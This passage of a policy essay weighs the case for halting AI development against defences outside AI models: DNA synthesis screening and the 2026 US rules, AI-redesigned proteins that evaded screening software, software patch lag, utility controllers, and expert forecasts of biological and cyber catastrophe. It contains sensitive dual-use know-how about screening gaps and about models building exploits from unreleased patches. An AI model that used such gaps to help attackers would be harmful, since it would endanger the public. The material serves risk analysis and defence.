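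*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the choice between open and closed is too crude, and that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. A more precise rule might let developers release most models freely and delay only those that cross a capability threshold when testers deliberately retrain them for harm. American policy does not yet do this. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but reportedly does not cover open-weight ones. A company could therefore publish a model it can't recall without the review it might face before selling access to a closed model, which it could still withdraw.

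## Defences outside the AI model

A developer can't control someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. But to carry out an attack, he still has to order DNA, break into a network or take over a controller, and other people can stop him at those steps. Premise 4 of the case for a halt is that these outside defences can't keep up. The premise is weakest for synthetic DNA, where most of the tools exist and the biggest gap is in the law. It is strongest for small water and power utilities, which mostly know what to do but lack the money and staff, and can't easily switch off their equipment to make the changes.

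### How a DNA supplier checks an order

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, says that responsible suppliers first compare the order with sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

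The customer check matters because many flagged orders are legitimate. A vaccine team may need a fragment of a dangerous virus, and the software would flag its order just as it would a terrorist's. Only a person who knows something about the customer can tell the two apart, so screening costs more than the software alone.

Screening of DNA orders in the United States began as a private initiative. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private groups developed screening software for DNA companies a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many companies now follow a shared protocol, but Gammack calls it largely an honour system. Screening delays some orders and occasionally leads a company to turn a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

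The software needed for screening already exists. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists three free, open-source screening tools and finds that many companies want screening to be mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that in June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in a public letter asking for a legal requirement. The DNA companies have a commercial motive, since a law would make their cheaper rivals bear the same costs. Even so, their support removes a common objection to regulation, that the industry opposes it.

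### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Most DNA screening software checks whether an ordered sequence resembles a known dangerous one. It works well for known toxin genes but less well for unfamiliar sequences, because proteins with quite different sequences can sometimes have the same function. AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives, which is useful for making better medicines but could make dangerous orders harder to detect.

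In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through screening software. Thousands of the altered versions got through. A cross-sector group then wrote and deployed updated software. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that it can flag proteins of concern even after AI has altered their sequences.

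The team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked or been harmful. A protein is also much simpler than a virus. The study is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the software, but it provides little evidence of how close anyone was to exploiting it.

For premise 4, the repair is at least as important as the flaw. The researchers who found the weakness wanted to fix it, and they could reach the software's maintainers, who were few enough to coordinate. The repair worked, but the next one may be harder because the updated software still starts from proteins already known to be dangerous. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist described the larger challenge as predicting which proteins that don't yet exist would be a concern.

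*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will be inadequate once people can easily design new organisms, though it judges that ability to be considerably beyond today's most advanced AI. American rules were already moving away from such lists, and on 13 October 2026 the DNA screening standard was due to shift from what a sequence resembles to what it does. Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) reports that eleven days before that date the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers. Judging a sequence by its function is scientifically difficult, and suppliers had to prepare to do it without knowing what would meet the standard.

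### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the whole framework. People and institutions that receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The fullest account is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises the screening rule in the 2024 framework. (A nucleotide is one letter of a DNA sequence.)

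| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of screening software | Suppliers chose their own and vouched for it | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests and verifies it |
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
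| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution. This penalty probably matters most, because a university that might lose its grants has a strong reason to control what its laboratories buy.

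The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen. Terrorists are unlikely to hold federal research grants, so the policy protects against them only to the extent that suppliers screen more customers than it requires.

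王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other objections from biosecurity experts, as reported in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought that the minimum length still leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy those back but doesn't require them to. She also noted that people can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

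The timetable is slow compared with the spread of AI capabilities. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department. The replacement arrived 18 months later, 15 months past its deadline, and will not be fully in force until October 2027. The full 29 months is nearly five times the half-year that open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones. Little of the delay was due to scientific problems, since a framework already existed and the industry was in favour.

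Congress could close the domestic gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a companion effort, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a law that also covers resellers and makers of benchtop machines. A law would be harder for a later president to undo than an executive policy, which is another reason the industry prefers one.

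American law cannot bind a foreign supplier that never sells to Americans. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and proposes that the two governments discuss screening. The subject is promising because screening places little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to refuse. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that trade may achieve more than diplomacy, because if foreign suppliers have to screen in order to sell in the American market, many may do so for all their customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing parallel efforts.

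*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would probably fail, but one who knew which suppliers to avoid could still succeed, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public statements that leave attackers unsure.

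Monrad and colleagues say that many existing screening procedures may need further repairs because of advances in laboratory methods and AI agents over the previous six months. They are funding work on better procedures, but accept that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then put their effort elsewhere. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

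So the obstacle to screening in 2026 is mainly legal, because many suppliers are free not to screen. The technical obstacle is real and growing, but screening does not seem hopeless when its largest gap is a legal one.

### Different defences for loners and states

Screening is one of nine measures that RAND proposes in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August 2026. The report examines what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where a safeguard would hinder them. It concentrates on extreme cases, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which has killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. An event of that size has a natural precedent in the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million.

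RAND (2026) divides the nine measures into four groups. The table's last column draws on the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*.

| Measures | What they do | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | A person with few resources |
| One | Screen products and customers for biological materials | A person with few resources |
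| Two | Monitor the use of AI models and share warning signs | Determined attackers who can get round restrictions |
| Three | Provide early warning, trace the attacker and respond quickly to an outbreak | States and well-funded groups |

A lone attacker needs a company to sell him DNA and probably an AI model to tell him what to do with it, so a refusal from either may end the project. A state has its own scientists, laboratories and machines for making DNA, so refusals hardly affect it. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not on their own slow down a sophisticated state programme. But a state risks retaliation, so it has less reason to attack if it expects investigators to trace the attack back to it. It also has less reason to attack if it expects the victims to contain the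 outbreak quickly.

That division makes sense, but neither deterrence nor access controls would do much to stop a group that has money and trained biologists and doesn't fear punishment. RAND proposes catching such a group while it is preparing. The group might question several AI models, approach several DNA companies and buy equipment elsewhere. Each firm would see something slightly odd, but only a body that receives all the reports would see the pattern.

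No such body exists on the scale RAND has in mind, and no single company or government agency could build it alone. Companies already share some information, as Anthropic did after it blocked the researchers with military ties. Routine sharing is harder, because a DNA supplier that passes on details of customers who have done nothing wrong may breach confidentiality or break the law. RAND's call to clarify the law is therefore one of its more practical recommendations. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, and they see such reporting as an increasingly important complement to refusing requests.

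Axios notes that the strategy would restrict some of the biological tools and data behind recent medical advances, and Guerra proposes tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive data. Some of the safeguards would take years to build, and several would be ineffective if the United States acted alone. RAND does not quantify how much the nine measures would lower the risk, and doing so would be hard. The strategy does show that the outside defences have different weaknesses.

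### Finding and treating an outbreak

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices. If infections double every week, health authorities that detect an outbreak three weeks earlier face one-eighth as many cases and may still be able to trace contacts individually. The Belfer Center describes American outbreak detection as still too reactive, meaning that it mostly responds to outbreaks after they occur.

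Britain is setting up the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to an announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them in computing, credits to use their models, access to their strongest relevant systems and technical support. Credits are worth less to a laboratory than cash, because the companies that issue them set their price and because cash can also pay for staff, freezers and clinical trials. The lab has announced its plans and partners but has not yet reported any results.

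A halt would deprive the lab of future models, but it is hard to say how much that would hinder its work. AI may shorten the search for a vaccine, but testing it in people and manufacturing it take time that no model can remove. The lab's announced plan to work with Britain's medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies seems to reflect this.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that the main defence against such viruses is the ability to fight known ones, rather than entirely new defences. Its author, a bioengineering researcher, thinks that current AI can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent one from nothing, and that anyone making a virus still depends on the biological supply chain. The near-term threat therefore resembles those of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes.

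This is encouraging, because money spent on that ability is useful even if no attack comes. 王 reports that Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for the next pandemic, whether it is natural or deliberate. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that in June 2026 an American commission on biodefence added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and ways to identify an attacker.

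Unlike screening, these defences mostly lack money and time. No law prevents a government from stockpiling vaccines or monitoring sewage for new pathogens, and the basic methods exist. But building factories and training staff takes years, and governments have found it hard to keep paying for them between pandemics. Premise 4 is stronger here because, if someone could cause a large outbreak next year, a programme that starts now would be too late to help with much of it.

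### Repairing software before attackers use the flaws

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers to search for the same software flaws. The best public test of whether AI can also repair them is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and produced working repairs for 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs.

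They repaired four out of five of the planted flaws they found, which is a good result, and the models behind it are now old. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though the 18 real flaws they found suggest that they can find natural ones too. At these prices, finding flaws and writing the first draft of a repair no longer requires a large budget.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, begun in April 2026, applied the same idea with a much stronger model. The company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The project makes practical use of the diffusion lag, but it helps the software's users only if the repairs reach them before the lag ends.

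That last step is slow. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in the devices that connect company networks to the internet, and found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, taking a median of 32 days. These devices are among the most exposed a company owns, so it probably takes longer to fix flaws in the rest.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a customer takes 32 days to install it. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn the fix into a working attack, the customer is exposed for two days. If an AI model does the job in one day, the customer is exposed for 31. The exposure grows without either side finding anything new, because the attacker works faster and the customer still takes 32 days. GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, which suggests that the second case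 is now plausible.

Finding more flaws can also lengthen the queue of repairs waiting to be installed. If a company learns of ten flaws a week in the software it uses and takes four weeks to install each repair, it has 40 unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI raises the number to 50 a week and nothing else changes, it has 200. To get back to 40, it would have to install each repair in under six days. Some of the danger isn't new, because the flaws existed before anyone found them. But once a repair is published, the company has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, and it now has to do this five times as often.

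Because patches take weeks to install, defenders gain much less from each flaw they discover than Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes. The long-run advantage it predicts for defenders may still hold, since customers have no patches to install if the vendor searches its program thoroughly and fixes the flaws before release. For software already in use, the transition could be long and unpleasant.

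Companies could install security updates faster, but they have good reasons to be careful. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The accident did more damage than most attacks. A cautious company tests an update on a few machines first, which leaves the rest exposed in the meantime. AI could shorten this delay by testing updates automatically, although somebody still has to decide when a hospital can restart its computers.

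The open letter of 27 August 2026, which more than 100 people signed, warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The signatories include the AI companies whose models are reducing the time available, and some of them sell defensive products. Even so, the measured lag of about half a year supports their warning.

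Whether half a year is enough depends on the organisation. A browser company can write a repair and send it to most users within days. A hospital with old software may have nobody free to install repairs, and its supplier may have stopped issuing them. The hospital's problem is mainly a shortage of money and staff. But the South Korean banks with missing patches could afford the work and were already under supervision, so their problem was getting a large organisation to do routine work everywhere and on time. The technology for repairing software is improving quickly, but the people who install the repairs are not improving as quickly, which is the main reason premise 4 is plausible.

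### Controllers that cannot stop

The same difficulty is worse in a water plant. An office can restart a computer at night, but a controller that manages water pressure runs all the time. The operator has to have something else do its job, install the update, and check that every pump and valve still responds correctly. If the update causes a fault, people may lose their water supply, so a sensible engineer may leave a known weakness in place rather than install an untested update. For some old equipment, no update exists.

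*New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, on 18 recommendations from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. Strand thinks they are all good advice, but that utilities needed it 15 or 20 years ago and that such reports seldom offer a realistic way to follow it. He says operators can't even isolate some of their old systems from the rest of the network without causing serious problems.

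Utilities therefore rely heavily on measures that protect a controller without changing it.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the public internet | Strangers can no longer find and contact them directly | Intruders who come through the office network or a contractor's account |
| Segmentation, which puts barriers between parts of a network | An intruder in the office has to get past another barrier to reach the controls | Connections that staff need for their work, and ones they have forgotten |
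| Operating by hand | The service continues while the computers are off or untrustworthy | Damaged equipment, and staff who tire |

Disconnecting devices from the internet offers the most protection for the money. Both the attacks on American water systems in summer 2026 and the reconnaissance of Siemens controllers targeted devices that were reachable online. A utility can often disconnect such a device in a day, but the connection usually serves a purpose. A small town may have one technician, or a contractor two hours away, who watches the pumps from a laptop. If the town cuts that link, it needs a secure replacement or somebody on site.

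Network segmentation makes it harder for attackers who break into the office network to reach industrial systems. A well-segmented network in Monterrey might have had no server linking the two, or one that accepted connections only from a few approved machines. But segmentation is more likely to slow a capable intruder than to keep one out, and AI models are getting better at getting around it.

Manual operation still works after an attacker has taken over a utility's computers, because staff can switch them off and turn the valves by hand. How long staff can keep this up is a better measure of the utility's resilience than how many intrusions it blocks. The coalition's report cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

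The 85% figure is alarming, but the survey's test was demanding. An organisation that could keep only most of its service going for a week would fail, as would one that could run everything for only 47 hours. The respondents were also estimating, and few can have tried it. The survey counts organisations, so a small factory has the same weight as a city's water company. The result suggests that most utilities have no plan for a long attack, though it does not show that 85% of them would collapse on the third day. The British power plant that Iran-backed hackers reportedly shut down was out of action for four days.

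An invented example shows why two days might be the limit. A water company has 40 pumping stations, which a computer normally checks every few seconds. Without the computer, someone has to visit each station every four hours, and a visit takes half an hour including the drive. That is 240 visits and 120 hours of work a day, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with six operators could manage for a day by working them to exhaustion and skipping some visits. It could hire more people, but in ordinary years it would be paying them for work the computer does better.

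The obstacle for infrastructure is therefore mostly a lack of money, though the technical problem would take a long time to fix even with funding. The coalition asks for more cybersecurity funding for poorer operators, protection for equipment that can't be patched, and stronger requirements on manufacturers to build secure products. Legal requirements would improve the controllers that utilities buy from now on, but ordering a town to replace the ones already installed would do little if the town can't pay for new ones.

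Premise 4 holds for these utilities in the sense that they can't modernise within the half-year or so before open-weight models catch up. They can still take some steps in that time, such as disconnecting exposed controllers, changing default passwords, storing spare parts and practising a day of manual operation. These would not stop a determined state, but they would remove many of the easy targets that attackers went after in 2026.

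## Expert forecasts and risk models

Researchers can measure how often a classifier blocks a request or how long a company takes to install a patch, but they can't test how often all the defences together would prevent a catastrophe. Instead, they ask specialists and skilled forecasters for estimates, or split an attack into parts and estimate each part. In the main study of biological risk, experts thought that two safeguards together would remove most of the risk AI adds. A smaller survey about cyberattacks found much less agreement on how far safeguards would help.

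### Biological risk with and without safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

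The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated the baseline risk, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of skill by early 2026. For some scenarios they also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. Superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts on how AI skill would change the risk.

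| Scenario | Risk in a year | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | About 330 years |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | About 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

If AI could help half of non-experts make the virus, the risk would be just over four times the baseline. The two safeguards would then cut that risk by 68%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points AI had added, or about 89%.

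The two safeguards are a requirement that frontier models stay closed and protected against jailbreaks, and laws in major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If the median expert is right, premises 2 and 4 can't both be true for biology, because easily defeated safeguards and screening that can't keep up would not cut the risk by two-thirds. But the estimate covers both measures together, so it doesn't show which premise is wrong.

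The 0.4% forecast is also no evidence against premise 3, because it assumes a rule that keeps frontier models closed, which excludes the problem of downloadable ones. If the two measures contribute equally, each alone leaves about 57% of the risk. On that assumption, if attackers can download an equally capable model, only screening still works, and the risk is about 0.7%, more than twice the baseline. At the end of 2026, open-weight models were about half a year behind closed ones, and American screening rules covered only buyers with federal funding. The 0.4% forecast therefore depends on policies that governments have not adopted.

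The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a halt would reduce the risk. Stopping development before AI could help novices this much would keep the annual risk at 0.3%, which is 0.1 percentage points lower than with both safeguards and 0.95 points lower than with neither. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, that means 100 fewer expected deaths a year than with both safeguards, or 950 fewer than with neither.

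GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a December 2025 report from a research non-profit, models an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. It supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a separate study of the practical side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. Larger epidemics would raise both the deaths and the damage.

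If the 10,000 deaths correspond to the increase of 0.5 percentage points, the average epidemic in this model kills about 2 million people. At that size, a halt would prevent 2,000 expected deaths a year if governments and companies had adopted both safeguards, and 19,000 if they had adopted neither. The two studies support the same conclusion, but Luca Righetti wrote the GovAI report and co-wrote the larger study, so they are not fully independent.

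### What has happened since

By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had met one of the conditions by matching the best virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected AI to do this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Nothing suggests that AI has met the condition about influenza, and in the bench trial with mid-2025 models, only about 5% of novices with AI completed an easier sequence of tasks.

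Taken literally, the study now implies a risk of 1.5% for 2028, but a later survey suggests that this is too high. The institute has not repeated the original study, but in connection with the bench trial it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question: how likely is a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that results in at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage? The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline, even though o3 had already matched virologists by the time of the survey.

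The later panel had different members in different proportions, which may explain part of the gap. A high test score may also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after models have achieved it and no epidemic has followed. Either way, a forecast tied to a benchmark is a weak basis for halting development, given how much would be lost.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results.

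The panel's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded at the core laboratory tasks. The earlier experts gave 1.25% for a case in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. Forecasters therefore seem to agree fairly well on the risk if laboratory skill became widespread. But the panel's median forecast was that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

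### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group about a wider range of harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

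The panel considered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies added no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that those groups made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The top level, catastrophic, meant harm that killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy.

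| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" matches misuse more closely, because it covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system that pursues its own goals. The categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some disasters twice.

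Of the five risks that the panel rated most severe, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks had the two highest estimated chances of catastrophe. Both tied with competition between developers on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

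The experts expected pragmatic measures to cut each risk by a little over 40%, compared with 68% for closed models and DNA screening in the biological study. But the biological study named specific measures, while Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description short, so each expert imagined a different package. They also did not ask which measures would work. Supporters of safeguards and supporters of a halt can both cite the results, because the expected reduction is large but 12% remains. However, the study did not ask the panel how much a halt would achieve.

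The percentages are surprisingly high. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant. That is about three times the 1.5% in the biological study, although this panel's threshold for deaths was ten times as high. The difference probably comes from the many other ways to reach the top level, including financial losses and weapons used by states.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The GovAI bioterrorism report's figures value a death at about $12 million, so a million deaths would equal $12 trillion, or 120 times the $100 billion financial threshold. Ordinary crime could also pass the financial threshold without any single large attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised losses 4%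 above the central estimate, the extra losses would reach $100 billion in five years.

The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea and split the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Even with mitigation, the panel put all 24 risks at 5% or more, so some of the probability may reflect reluctance to give any outcome zero. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and comparing the risks is more useful than relying on any one percentage.

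### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

In GovAI's July 2026 report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe considers a cyberattack on the American grid that causes $100 billion in economic damage. He estimates that this much damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That comes to $1,000 for each person affected, or about $143 a day.

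The scenario involves 700 million person-days without power, making it about 10,000 times as disruptive as the worst recorded attack on a grid. That ratio puts the recorded attack at about 70,000 person-days, equivalent to 210,000 people losing power for eight hours.

Van der Merwe analyses two ways to cause such a blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascade of failures and then keep the power from coming back. He finds no single technical problem whose solution would make either attack possible. The main obstacle seems to be organisational, because the attacker has to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

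A model that finds software flaws faster would help an attacker with one task, but the attacker would still have to coordinate all the others. Agents that could run many different intrusions at once would ease the main constraint. The South Korean bank attacks, in which one person may have hit 16 firms in about two weeks, are therefore a more relevant warning than a high score on a test of a single skill. But those firms shared simple weaknesses, while the grid attack would have to work against varied equipment and last for a week.

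The report concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions specific to it. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably already pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may be able to carry one out without AI, but outside a war they have good reason to fear retaliation. It is unclear how giving them better tools would affect the risk.

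GovAI judges attacks that cause $10 billion in damage to be qualitatively easier than larger ones and suggests that they may make better thresholds. At the same cost per person, such an attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week. It would require fewer simultaneous successes, and the chance of succeeding at every target falls quickly as the number of targets grows. An attacker with an independent 90% chance at each target has about a 35% chance of succeeding at all of ten targets, and less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of succeeding at all of a hundred.

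Fear of retaliation also gives attackers a reason to keep attacks smaller. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a state-level attacker who wants the ability to cause billions of dollars in losses during a future crisis without making retaliation certain. About a million customers lose power in that scenario, and another scenario concerns a single regional utility with around 500,000 customers. In both, the attacker is among the world's most capable cyber organisations, so even an attack that causes well under $100 billion in losses may be beyond most criminals.

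The cost of a given blackout is uncertain. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack that cut power to 93 million Americans would cost $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. Those estimates are about two to ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people. The two scenarios may differ in how long the power stays off and which losses they include.

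### Attacks with a precedent

Computer worms are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that two worms released in 2017 cost about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya), and that worse versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion.

In the worm scenario, unlike the grid scenario, one technical task is much harder than the rest. The creator needs an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that works without any action by the victim. Both 2017 worms used exploits developed by the NSA and appeared within two months of a public leak of those exploits. If AI could develop such an exploit, many more people might be able to launch a worm.

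Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each wave. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit after working alone for three months. By default, they assumed that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. Under this scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

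The median respondent thought the risk would fall if models stayed closed with safeguards, or if vetted defenders had four months with unrestricted models before an open-weight release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and others argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. Respondents also expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, which fits Anthropic's jailbreak tests.

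The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Claude Mythos, which came after the forecasts, was much better at developing exploits. They do not think any publicly available model has reached this level, but they cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would reach it. Given the lag Epoch AI has measured for open-weight models, such a model could appear around the end of 2026. Premise 3 therefore matters more to the worm forecast than the strength of any company's safeguards.

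### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters can't check their predictions of AI-enabled catastrophes against past cases, as a motor insurer can with millions of accidents. Even ordinary cyberattacks provide only a few large cases. Halstead noted in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the largest attacks usually cause hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, which makes NotPetya an outlier. In the same article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz warned that the lack of data on AI could make people feel safer than they are.

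Several years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about which risk estimates are accurate. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's used a benchmark of 1 in 200 for the likelihood of its blackout scenario. If that means 0.5% a year, the chance of no such attack in the following 11 years was about 95%. Similarly, 2028 will probably end without a human-caused epidemic, whether the true risk was 0.005% or 1%.

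In the 77-person survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, which is at most once in 20,000 years, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least once a century. The median of 0.3% doesn't show this 200-fold gap. Forecasters this far apart could reasonably disagree about whether a halt is urgent or absurd.

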